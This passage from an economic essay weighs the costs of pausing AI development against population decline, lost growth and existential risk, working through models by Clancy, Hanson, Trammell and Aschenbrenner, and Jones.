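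Superintelligence may not be the only way to avoid these deaths. One commenter complained that Bostrom's paper doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to slow ageing without it. Bostrom had acknowledged that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer wait. In the discussion, he added that progress on longevity has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility is a good reason to exempt medical AI from a delay. If existing or specialised systems could prevent a fifth of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the death toll of waiting for superintelligence would fall by a fifth.

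### A trillion dollars from a tenth of a point

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy estimates the value of a very small increase in growth. American income per person grows by about 2 percent a year in the long run. Clancy supposes that it grows by 2.1 percent for one year and then returns to 2 percent. Income would stay about 0.1 percent higher than otherwise, because each year's growth builds on the level already reached. He compares this to a runner who sprints briefly and stays ahead after returning to the old pace.

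Income per person is about 90,000 dollars, so 0.1 percent is 90 dollars a year. The average American is about 40, so Clancy counts 25 years of that gain, up to retirement at 65.

He also counts a gain in health. American life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades, except for an interruption during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since growth of 2.1 percent is a twentieth faster than 2 percent, he assumes that life expectancy also improves a twentieth faster that year, which adds 0.005 years. He values a year of life at 282,000 dollars, the lowest figure in a range the US Department of Health and Human Services uses.

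| | Income | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per person | 90 dollars a year | 0.005 years of life, or 1.8 days |
| Value per person | 2,250 dollars over 25 years | 1,410 dollars |
| Value for 340 million Americans | 765 billion dollars | 479 billion dollars |

The total is about 1.2 trillion dollars, of which only 30.6 billion arrives as income in the first year. This rough sum leaves out population change, people not yet born, and the discounting of later benefits. Clancy also built a model that includes all three, and its default settings give 1.2 trillion as well. The model, presented in Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), follows both growth paths for 300 years, then calculates how much cash, paid today, would leave people as well off as the faster growth would.

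Clancy argues for faster progress in general and doesn't discuss AI delays, but his calculation also applies to lost growth. If new AI models would have added half a percentage point to American growth, going without them for a year would cost five times as much, or about 6 trillion dollars, which is a fifth of a year's national income. The loss lasts only if growth doesn't speed up later and close the gap.

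The health figure, which makes up nearly two-fifths of the total, assumes that medicine speeds up in proportion to the economy, but AI may not fit that assumption. A model that mainly helps programmers might raise incomes and do little for life expectancy, while one that cures cancer would do the reverse. Anyone who counts the deaths from a delay separately should leave out Clancy's health figure to avoid counting some of the same lives twice.

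Readers may also doubt that gains of 90 dollars and less than two days of life per person matter. Clancy replies that intuitions about a single person mislead when hundreds of millions share the gain, and that the extra days add up to more than a million years. Philosophers have long disputed whether small benefits add up in this way. But supporters of delay who rely on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* have little standing to object, because they multiply tiny changes in probability by vast numbers of future people.

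Population decline doesn't strengthen this argument. The total loss from a year of delay is large because so many people would share the benefits. With a tenth fewer people, it would be about a tenth smaller.

Some opponents of a pause expect each year of delay to do more harm than the last. They compare stopping AI today to stopping electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many then, but much of the next century's progress depended on it. If AI comes to drive most economic growth, stopping it would stop most growth. On that view, a year's delay now is less harmful than one in the 2030s. Bostrom, by contrast, suggested in the discussion of his paper that any pause should come as late as possible, in part because weaker AI might speed up longevity research in the meantime. So the best time for a pause depends on what people can do with the year, even if later delays do more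 harm.

### "Precisely when we actually need them"

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, connects AI to population decline. According to the summary of his January 2026 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he explains why AI is arriving at the perfect moment to counter "demographic collapse". His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in this argument.

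Andreessen (2026) says in *Marc Andreessen* that productivity in the United States has grown about half as fast during his lifetime as it did between 1940 and 1970, and about a third as fast as it did between 1870 and 1940. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in many countries, including China and the United States, and he expects governments to admit fewer immigrants. He argues that an economy with fewer workers and little new technology would shrink, and that without AI "we'd be in a panic right now" about that. Instead, he says, "we're going to have AI and robots precisely when we actually need them".

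He argues that if the number of workers falls, the remaining ones become more valuable, and machines take over work that nobody is left to do. He thinks mass unemployment would require productivity to grow by 10 to 50 percent a year, far faster than it ever has in any economy. Even tripling productivity growth would only return the pace of change in jobs to that of 1870 to 1930, which he describes as a period of opportunity.

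Andreessen is concerned with who will do the work in the next ten to thirty years, while Jones's Empty Planet is about the supply of new ideas over many decades. Some countries have been losing workers for years, so supporters of a short delay can't answer Andreessen by saying that the world population won't peak until the 2050s.

But his timing is much looser than "precisely" suggests. He predicts shortages over the next few decades and depopulation over the next hundred years, and neither forecast gives a reason to prefer AI in 2028 to AI in 2030. The panic he describes would happen in a world that never gets AI. He was making the argument to reassure people about their jobs, and he didn't estimate how much harm a pause would do.

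His case is also weaker for the United States than for most rich countries, because the UN expects immigration to keep the US population growing. If lower immigration leaves the country short of workers, Congress can reverse that far more quickly than any government has managed to raise birth rates.

### How fast ageing countries lose workers

Japan's workforce has been shrinking the longest. The country had about 87 million people aged 15 to 64 in 1995 and about 74 million in 2023, an average fall of 0.6 percent a year. In China, the number aged 16 to 59 fell by nearly 7 million in 2024, or 0.8 percent. Under official projections, South Korea's population aged 15 to 64 will fall from about 36.7 million in 2022 to 33.4 million in 2032, a little over 0.9 percent a year.

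| Country | Yearly fall in working-age population | Over two years | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (average, 1995–2023) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| China (2024) | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| South Korea (projected, 2022–2032) | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

These losses will happen with or without a delay, but during a delay AI isn't there to make up for them. Suppose that, from the day they arrive, AI and robots could replace every worker South Korea loses, and a delay postpones that day by two years. By the end of the delay, the country has about 2 percent fewer workers than at the start, so the shortage averages about 1 percent over the two years. If wages make up two-thirds of national income, this costs a little over 1 percent of one year's output. A three-year delay costs nearly 3 percent, because the shortage grows each year.

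That counts only workers lost during the delay. Japan's working-age population had already fallen by about 15 percent, and AI that could fill the whole gap would be worth far more. But AI that could do the work of 15 percent of Japan's workers would also be very valuable in a country with a growing workforce. Most of its value would come from the work it does, and population decline would add to that value by making workers scarcer.

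Countries can also respond by getting more people into work and raising retirement ages. Japan's working-age population fell between 1995 and 2024, but the number of people working rose because many more women and older people took jobs. Such gains can't continue forever, and South Korea's workforce will shrink faster once the very small generations born since the late 2010s reach working age. But they can offset a few years of decline. If a career lasts about 45 years, having everyone retire one year later raises the number of workers by roughly 2 percent, about as many as South Korea loses in two years. China began raising its retirement ages gradually in 2025.

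How much a pause would hurt an ageing country also depends largely on how much it would slow robotics. Such a country needs people to lift patients, repair roofs and drive buses, and better chatbots won't do those jobs. Andreessen says "AI and robots", and the robots would do most of this work.

The recent collapse in births will make almost no difference to labour supply during a short delay. If more children had been born in South Korea in 2023, they wouldn't have been looking for work until the 2040s. In the meantime, parents with fewer children may work more. Nearly all the workers any country will have in 2035 have already been born, so forecasts of labour shortages over the next decade are much more reliable than forecasts of the population peak.

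### If the benefits come late, or a catastrophe comes first

Supporters of delay reply that each of these arguments assumes AI would deliver large benefits soon after launch, and that the risk of catastrophe is too small to cancel them.

Andreessen himself doubts that the benefits will come quickly. He expects incremental change because regulations, unions and professional monopolies protect so much of the economy. Medicine is his main example. He thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly a better doctor than the one most people have, yet it can't get a medical licence or prescribe drugs, and he expects doctors to block anything that threatens their jobs. If he is right, AI is less likely to start saving tens of millions of lives a year soon after its release. Regulators will presumably also want to test any treatment for ageing on people and follow them for years.

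If testing and licensing take fifteen years whenever AI arrives, a two-year delay still moves every cure back by two years, so slow delivery is a weaker reply than it looks. The delay does less harm only if people use it to shorten the steps that follow. Governments could change licensing rules for AI doctors while frontier development is paused, and laboratories could run trials of drugs that existing AI has helped to design. If the rules would have taken two more years to change anyway, better AI doctors would have had to wait that long even without the pause.

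Whether to delay AI depends on how much waiting would lower the risk of catastrophe, not only on how large the risk is. Some opponents of a pause say that living people should want AI sooner if the risk of extinction is below about 15 percent, and that only a very high risk, perhaps above 50 percent, would clearly justify waiting. But if waiting a year would halve a 10 percent risk, it would be well worth doing. If the risk were 40 percent and no amount of waiting could lower it, a delay would only postpone the danger, and the choice would be whether to build the technology at all.

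With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point prevents 82 million expected deaths, somewhat more than the 62 million people who die in a year. So if AI would end nearly all deaths, and all that matters is how many living people die, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If AI would end only half of deaths, the delay has to lower the risk by less than 0.4 points. Bostrom's fuller models show how the answer changes with people's ages and the length of the delay.

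Some opponents of delay also question how much an AI takeover would destroy. They argue that an asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization on Earth, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build a new one, with experiences as valuable as ours. In that case, much of the value that Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* describes would survive, and the interests of people alive today would matter more. This depends on whether the AI systems would be conscious and care about worthwhile things, which nobody knows. Even if they would, everyone alive today could still die, so the comparison with 82 million expected deaths would still apply.

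Some outcomes may be worse than death. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter described a future in which a few powerful people control AI and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. A count of deaths would not include this harm, so if a delay made such a future less likely, the delay would be worth more than the count suggests.

Clancy's prices give another way to compare the two sides. If the average American has 40 years left to live, then at 282,000 dollars a year, the remaining lives of 340 million Americans are worth about 3,800 trillion dollars. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point is therefore worth about 38 trillion dollars. A one-year delay that cost half a percentage point of growth, or about 6 trillion dollars, would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by about 0.16 points. If AI would have added ten points to growth that year,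 the delay would cost about 124 trillion dollars and would have to lower the chance by more than three points.

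## The case that the danger lies in a halt lasting decades

Some people would accept a delay of a few years but fear one lasting decades. Matthew Barnett, for example, argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one. On demographic grounds, the worry is that a long halt could leave the world with too few people, or too weak an economy, to resume AI development.

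### Hanson's innovation halt

The economist Robin Hanson expects a shrinking population to bring innovation close to a stop. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he explains past growth as a balance between two forces. People try the easiest and most valuable ideas first, so good ideas get harder to find. But a richer world with better tools can pursue more of them. These forces have roughly cancelled out, so the world economy has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. A shrinking economy can pursue fewer ideas, and the easy ones are already gone.

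Hanson therefore treats the rate of innovation as proportional to the size of the world economy. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he expects population to peak in about thirty years, the economy to decline with it, and innovation to "grind to a halt". Innovation would restart only well after fertility rises again, plausibly many centuries later. He calls this an "innovation pause", but "innovation halt" is a better name because nobody would choose it or plan its end, and because the term avoids confusion with a pause in AI.

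In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he puts the start at about forty years from now and describes how the decline might end. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, would keep growing and eventually make up most of humanity, much as Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. He expects them to discard many modern values and inventions.

Cheap human-level AI could prevent all this, because machines would replace the missing people. Hanson thinks it will be hard to build in time, and that policies to slow AI will make it harder.

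### How much innovation is left

To estimate how much innovation remains, Hanson assumes that the world economy keeps doubling every $D$ years until the peak, then switches at once to halving every $H$ years, forever. A declining economy of this kind produces only a finite total, however long it lasts. He asks how many more years of ordinary growth, $T$, would produce the same total:

$$\int_0^T 2^{t/D}\,dt = \int_0^\infty 2^{-t/H}\,dt, \quad \text{so} \quad T = D\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{H}{D}\right)$$

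If innovation is proportional to output, the whole decline produces as much innovation as $T$ more years of growth would. Hanson sets $D$ at 23.9 years, the average since 1980. He uses population as a proxy for the economy and calculates $H$ from fertility, assuming 30-year generations.

| World fertility | Halving time | Innovation left after the peak | Total, with 30 years of growth before it |
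|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

These are years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, and they would be spread over a much longer period. Hanson thinks they are slightly too high, because a real economy would slow before it shrank. He also allows that population may peak later than he assumes.

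Hanson's assumptions are less alarming over the decades relevant to an AI delay. The economy would grow to about 2.4 times its present size before the peak. If it then halved every 60 years, it would fall back to today's level more than a century from now, and if it halved every 30 years, in almost seventy years. In 2077, after a fifty-year AI halt, the world would still produce 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as it does now in these two cases, so by Hanson's rule it would also find new ideas faster than it does today.

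"Halt" is therefore a strong word. A reply to *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* points out that a smaller economy innovates less but doesn't stop innovating, because the people who remain still have ideas.

Another reader of Hanson's estimate argued that the slower pace needn't be a loss. If half as many people find half as many ideas each year, progress takes twice as many years, but the same number of person-years pass at each level of technology, so the average human life is no worse. This argument fails if letting time pass is itself dangerous.

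### Why standing still may be dangerous

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could be dangerous. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes a passage in which MacAskill asks readers to imagine how slow progress would be if all the world's new technology came from Switzerland. MacAskill thinks the whole world will be in that position once its population has shrunk and researchers have made the easier discoveries, even if its scientific institutions are excellent.

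The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains why he considers this dangerous. People have nuclear weapons and can engineer pathogens, but have no good defence against either. Staying at that level of technology for thousands of years means "buying a lot of lottery tickets for world destruction". Slow growth may also prolong itself, because people who no longer expect to get richer fight over what there is and become less willing to invest in the future.

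If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one is 63 percent over a thousand years, about 5 percent over fifty years, and 0.2 percent over two years. MacAskill's argument is therefore powerful against stagnation that lasts millennia but weak against any delay with an end date.

A blogger who summarised a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, and added his own views, was more pessimistic about the near future. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but he thought that without AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century. He worried most about engineered pathogens, then about some combination of stagnation, authoritarian politics and collapsing fertility. He still favoured short, carefully designed pauses, because he expected these problems to take a few generations to become critical.

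If a 50 percent risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.7 percent a year, and a two-year wait would add about 1.4 percentage points of risk. He thinks the danger comes later than an even spread implies, so a short pause now would add less. A critic replied that his evidence for social decline showed slower progress and rising costs in some services, which are far from collapse. One of the sources even projected that world population would be growing slightly in 2100. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't address the danger from engineered pathogens.

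### How faster growth can lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most careful version of the argument that slowing technology can make catastrophe more likely. They begin with what they call state risk, which comes from technology that people already have. Let $\delta(A)$ be the yearly risk of catastrophe at technology level $A$, and let $\dot{A}$ be the speed at which technology advances. The chance of surviving indefinitely is $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is the cumulative risk:

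$$X = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

The second integral adds up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. If people pass through a dangerous level twice as fast, they face its risk for half as long. So faster progress lowers the total risk, even if it raises the risk in the next few years.

If $X$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation makes $X$ infinite because even a small yearly risk adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, one would presumably end in war.

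None of this shows that more advanced technology will eventually be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on policy for that. They argue that as a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives and people have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution. In a passage reprinted in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner says that people who get rich sooner also shift resources to safety sooner.

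*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be an example of this shift. But voters can see smog and heatwaves, and they may not respond as readily to a catastrophe that has never happened.

The risk must also fall fast enough. In the model, whether it does depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely if each doubling of consumption improves life by less than the last one did. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

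Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent today and technology that improves by 2 percent a year. The yearly risk starts to fall after about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 points. Freezing all technology at today's level before letting it carry on as before would lower the chance, adding 0.001 to $X$ for each year of waiting.

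| Length of the freeze | Fall in the 65 percent chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.13 points |
| 10 years | 0.65 points |
| 20 years | 1.3 points |
| 50 years | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 years | 41 points |

In the abstract of an earlier version, Aschenbrenner wrote that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity". The later simulation doesn't support that claim for a freeze of a few years. It suggests that freezing all technology for fifty years would be a serious loss, though halting only AI for that long would do less harm because vaccines and other defences would keep improving.

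### When slowing down is safer

People usually propose AI delays because they fear the step to a more capable system, which is a different kind of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it transition risk, meaning risk from developing a technology rather than from having it, so stopping for good would avoid it entirely. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to $\dot{A}^{\zeta}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, each step carries a fixed risk, so speed doesn't change the total. If $\zeta$ is above 1, rushing makes each step more dangerous, so going slower lowers the total risk. Amodei's argument that developers need another year or two for safety research fits this second case.

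A society that already makes sacrifices for safety can respond to faster progress by making larger ones. In the model, with the simulation's numbers, this raises the value of $\zeta$ above which speed is harmful from 1 to as much as 5. The two economists warn that the model overstates the effect of policy because it assumes that one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. This is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases but not of the protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

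*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI companies. While a pause lasts, it removes the danger of advancing to a stronger model, but models already in use can still cause harm.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together. They acknowledge that slowing one dangerous technology while defences against it improve can lower the total risk. An AI delay is closer to this than to a general slowdown, although it also slows any defences that better AI would have helped people develop.

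Their model also assumes sensible policy. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that governments may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, however rich their citizens are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in effect, that slowing down helps only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. A race between AI companies, or between the United States and China, could be such a failure.

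The 2024 model treats technology as the source of the risk, which largely answers another objection. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model attributed the risk to consumption, when technology is the more plausible cause of the worst dangers.

In the abstract of the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a reason not to halt all technological progress, but it doesn't establish how fast AI in particular should advance. Aschenbrenner also acknowledged in an earlier abstract that faster growth raises the risk at first and lowers it only in the long run. It therefore matters whose risk people want to reduce, since people alive today would face much of the early danger and miss much of the later safety.

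### Whether stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction

Some longtermists, who believe that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks, consider permanent stagnation nearly as bad as extinction. They imagine that humanity never builds advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as people live now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. With ten billion people alive at a time, that comes to roughly $10^{13}$ lives. Bostrom estimated that a settled supercluster could hold $10^{38}$ lives in a single century, and the difference between $10^{13}$ lives and none is tiny by comparison.

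The comparison depends on the claim that people can't settle space without advanced AI. Longtermists who make this claim argue that the engineering and coordination would be too difficult, but they don't show that humans would still fail after 100,000 years of trying. The comparison also depends on the impersonal view, because people alive today would lose their lives in an extinction but would live them out under stagnation.

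Above all, the comparison with extinction applies only if stagnation is permanent. If people resume AI development after fifty years and the future lasts a billion years, they lose one twenty-millionth of it. A fifty-year halt is nearly as bad as extinction only if it leaves people unable to resume development.

### Could a smaller world finish building AI?

A twenty-year halt beginning in 2027 would end before either projected population peak. A fifty-year halt would end about twenty years after the peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, and several years before the one the UN expects. Even in the UN's low scenario, the world would have 7 billion people in 2100, about as many as in 2011, the year before a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the modern boom in AI.

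Frontier AI also needs few people compared with most industries. If 50,000 researchers and engineers do the essential work, they make up about one in every 160,000 people alive today. With a population one-fifth smaller, the field could stay the same size by recruiting one in 130,000.

MacAskill himself thinks if a disaster killed 99 percent of humanity, the survivors could probably rebuild, though they might struggle to industrialise again without easily mined coal. If 80 million survivors could rebuild industry, 7 or 8 billion people could presumably return to AI research. But the survivors would be rebuilding things people already knew how to make, and nobody has yet built human-level AI.

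How much new research remains therefore matters. Jones's worry about population concerns endless growth, which needs a constant supply of new ideas, but finishing one technology takes a fixed amount of work. If research effort shrinks in line with population, a world whose population halves every $H$ years can still do a total of $H/\ln 2$ years of work at the pace it had when the decline began. Waiting uses up part of that total. The table assumes that population peaks in 2056 and the halt begins in 2027.

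| Halving time | Work still possible from the peak | After a 50-year halt (2077) | After a 100-year halt (2127) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 43 years | 27 years | 8 years |
| 60 years | 87 years | 68 years | 38 years |
| 120 years | 173 years | 153 years | 115 years |

People who want to stop AI development now usually do so because they think dangerous systems are only years away. If they are right, little work remains, and even the fastest-shrinking world in the table could finish it after a fifty-year halt. If AI needs many more decades of research, a long halt could put it out of reach, but then there is less reason to stop today. The worrying case combines a halt of a century or more, very low fertility, and a technology that turns out to be much harder to develop than it looks in 2026.

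### What would survive, and what wouldn't

The written knowledge would be easy to keep. Researchers have published many of the main methods, and many people hold copies of open models. People could also use existing models to explain those methods and write much of the code. Someone would have to keep copying the files, because storage devices fail, but that would cost little.

Chips are harder to preserve. Most of today's AI chips would be worn out or obsolete after twenty years, so restarting depends on whether factories are still making advanced ones. If they are, waiting can make it easier to catch up. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that would have spent half its computing power on its original research path can start a year late and follow the same path with one eighth. That pace can't last for decades, because it would mean a trillionfold increase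 in twenty years, but even doubling every two years would give about a thousandfold increase over the same period.

A halt that works by restricting chips would prevent some of this. Under the "hardwired" pause, companies would still make chips for running existing models, so engineers would keep many of the skills they need. A ban that removed most of the demand for advanced chips would be worse, because new chip factories cost billions of dollars and companies build them only if they expect enormous sales. Population decline alone is unlikely to shrink the market below its present size by 2077, if Hanson's assumptions about the economy are roughly right. But much advanced chipmaking takes place in Taiwan and South Korea, where fertility is among the lowest in the world, so the industry may struggle to find engineers long before demand for chips falls too low.

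People also carry knowledge that nobody writes down. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers took years to relearn how to make it. Someone who trained frontier models at 30 would be 50 after a twenty-year AI halt and could teach others, but would be 80 after a fifty-year halt.

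Older electorates might not want to resume AI development. They may prefer to spend public money on pensions and care, and they would gain less from research that takes a long time to produce results. But they also have the most to gain from new medicine and from robots that help with daily life, and they can't wait long for either. It isn't clear which motive would be stronger. Hanson's insular communities are a stronger reason to expect lasting opposition, but they would take many generations to become a majority.

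### Past progress and untapped talent

Critics of Hanson also point out that far smaller populations have been highly inventive. The world had about a billion people in 1800 and 1.6 billion in 1900, and during that century inventors developed railways, the telephone and electric lighting. Some critics cite the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century but didn't prevent the Renaissance. Others think better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of today's population.

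These examples show that a small population can innovate, but not that it could keep up today's pace. Inventors in 1800 had easier discoveries within reach. The Black Death is also a poor test because Europe's population eventually recovered, whereas Hanson expects the coming decline to last for centuries.

Untapped talent is a better answer. Many people who could do research never get the chance, and Schliesser complains that neither Jones nor MacAskill seriously considers what would happen if much of the world had an education as good as Switzerland's. Tripling the number of researchers through better schooling and more research jobs would sustain growth for about twenty years if research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, as Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the United States. After that, the world would need still more researchers.

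Twenty years is a modest gain against centuries of decline, but it could matter much more for AI, since a larger group of researchers might need only a decade or two to finish the work. There is also time to train them, because a child who starts school in 2030 could be doing research by the mid-2050s, around the earlier of the two projected peaks.

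## How much population decline adds to the cost of a delay

Population decline adds to the losses from an AI delay if it slows progress while people wait. Charles Jones's Empty Planet model can be used to estimate these added losses. They are almost zero for a delay of a few years, and changing the model's assumptions makes little difference. The model leaves out one reason an ageing world might want AI sooner, which is its reliance on labour-saving technology to replace missing workers.

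### Living standards in a shrinking world

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works with three equations:

$$Y_t = A_t^{\sigma} N_t, \qquad \frac{\dot A_t}{A_t} = \alpha N_t^{\lambda} A_t^{-\beta}, \qquad N_t = N_0 e^{-\eta t}$$

$Y$ is total output, $N$ is the number of people and $A$ is the stock of ideas. In the first equation, twice as many people produce twice as much because everyone can use the same ideas, so income per person depends only on $A$. Jones sets $\sigma$ to 1, which makes income per person grow as fast as the stock of ideas.

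The second equation determines how fast that stock grows. More people find more ideas, and $\lambda$ measures how much they duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. Ideas get harder to find as the stock grows, and a larger $\beta$ makes this happen faster ($\alpha$ only sets the scale). In the third equation, the population shrinks at the rate $\eta$. Everyone in the model both works and has ideas, so there are no separate researchers.

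If $\beta$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, ideas never get harder to find. This is a simple version of the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth theory, in which a constant population gets richer at a steady rate forever. With a shrinking population, income per person levels off at $e^{g/\eta}$ times its starting level, where $g$ is the initial growth rate. If income per person initially grows by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as today.

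The evidence from Bloom and his co-authors suggests that $\beta$ is well above 0. Their estimates fit either $\beta = 3$ with $\lambda = 1$, or $\beta = 2$ with $\lambda = 3/4$. Income then levels off at

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta g}{\lambda\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times its starting level. With the same growth and the same rate of decline, that is only 60 to 90 percent above today's income. A constant population, however small, would keep getting richer without limit, though more and more slowly.

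In his comments on *The End of Economic Growth?*, the Yale economist Samuel Kortum (2022) found it "wistful" to imagine the last million people on Earth but wasn't sure he minded if they were only 2.7 times richer than us. If the world's population shrank by 1 percent a year, it would fall to one million in about 900 years.

Jones also reports that the stock of ideas takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level if ideas get harder to find, and around 250 years if they don't. He says these half-lives are for the values he has just used, which include a population decline of 1 percent a year, but they appear to be for half a percent. The formulas in his Appendix A.A2 and, for Romer's case, A.A1 give 86, 133 and 252 years at half a percent, but 49, 73 and 97 years at 1 percent. The slip doesn't affect the rest of his argument, but it makes a world whose population shrinks by 1 percent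 a year look much slower to stagnate than it would be.

Jones points out that a shrinking population would not keep getting richer from the machines and buildings it inherits. These wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent or less, so capital per person would settle at a constant level. He also assumes that no knowledge is lost. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall. He mentions Tasmania, whose people lost technology over thousands of years, although Michael Kremer, the economist who drew attention to the case, thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

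### The loss by length of delay

Jones doesn't discuss AI delays, but his formula for income per person also covers the early years:

$$\frac{y_t}{y_0} = \left[1+\frac{\beta g}{\lambda\eta}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\eta t}\right)\right]^{1/\beta}$$

The table below applies it with $\beta = 3$, $\lambda = 1$, initial growth of 1 percent and a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. These calculations are new, not Jones's. They compare income at the end of a delay with income under steady growth of 1 percent. This assumes that AI available from the start would have done just enough research to prevent any slowdown.

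| Length of delay | Income lost, shrinking population | Income lost, constant population | Growth rate at the end, shrinking population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.90% |
| 10 years | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.74% |
| 20 years | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.58% |
| 50 years | 19.6% | 17.7% | 0.33% |

For short delays, the loss rises roughly with the square of the length. The growth rate starts at 1 percent and at first falls by 3.5 percent of itself each year, so it is about 0.035 percentage points lower after one year and 0.07 points lower after two. These shortfalls add up, so the loss from a ten-year delay is nearly ten times the loss from a three-year one. The loss is the same whether people plan the ten years from the start or keep extending a shorter delay, so each extension adds more to the loss than the one before. Over fifty years, the square rule would give a loss of 44 percent, which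 is far too high because the growth rate falls more slowly as it gets closer to zero.

Population decline causes one-seventh of the initial slowdown. The initial 3.5 percent is the sum of $\beta g$, which is 3 percent, and $\lambda\eta$, which is 0.5 percent. The first term is the effect of ideas getting harder to find while the number of researchers stays constant, and the second is the effect of that number falling. Compared with a constant population, a shrinking one is poorer by about 0.02 percent after three years, 0.2 percent after ten, 0.6 percent after twenty, and 2.4 percent after fifty.

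On an American income of 90,000 dollars, 0.02 percent is about 19 dollars a year. By Matt Clancy's method, that comes to roughly 160 billion dollars for the United States. But by the same method, if new AI models would have added half a percentage point to growth in each of the three years, going without them would lower income by about 1.5 percent, more than seventy times as much as the population decline does. Nearly all of the economic case against a short delay would therefore remain even if the population were not declining.

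### If the population shrinks faster

Population may fall faster than 0.5 percent a year. With 30-year generations and a replacement rate of 2.1, that rate of decline corresponds to a lasting fertility rate of about 1.8. In passages from *Terra Incognita* that Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that probably only very religious societies will sustain 1.8. They expect fertility to hold near 1.5 in Northern Europe, end up around 1.2 in Latin America and stay near 1 in East Asia. Their best guess is that fertility will recover only slightly, as women have children they had postponed.

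Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, also found no rebound where the number of children women have in their lifetimes has fallen low. They warn that policies to encourage births can greatly affect a single year's figures without much changing how many children women eventually have.

A lasting fertility rate of 1.5 would shrink a population by about 1.1 percent a year, and a rate of 1.15 would shrink it by 2 percent. The next table shows how much poorer people would be than if the population stayed constant, with everything else as before.

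| Yearly population decline | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 0.08% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 8.0% |

Even if the population shrank by 2 percent a year, which would halve it every 35 years, a three-year delay would cost less than a tenth of a percent of everyone's income. A fifty-year halt would cost 8 percent, which is a large loss.

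The choice of growth model also makes little difference. With Jones's other values, $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 3/4$, the total loss is 0.1 percent after three years and 16 percent after fifty, instead of 0.15 and 19.6 percent. In Romer's version, population decline is the only cause of the slowdown, so none of the loss comes from ideas getting harder to find. In that version, a population decline of 0.5 percent a year lowers income by 0.02 percent after three years, 0.25 percent after ten and 5.6 percent after fifty.

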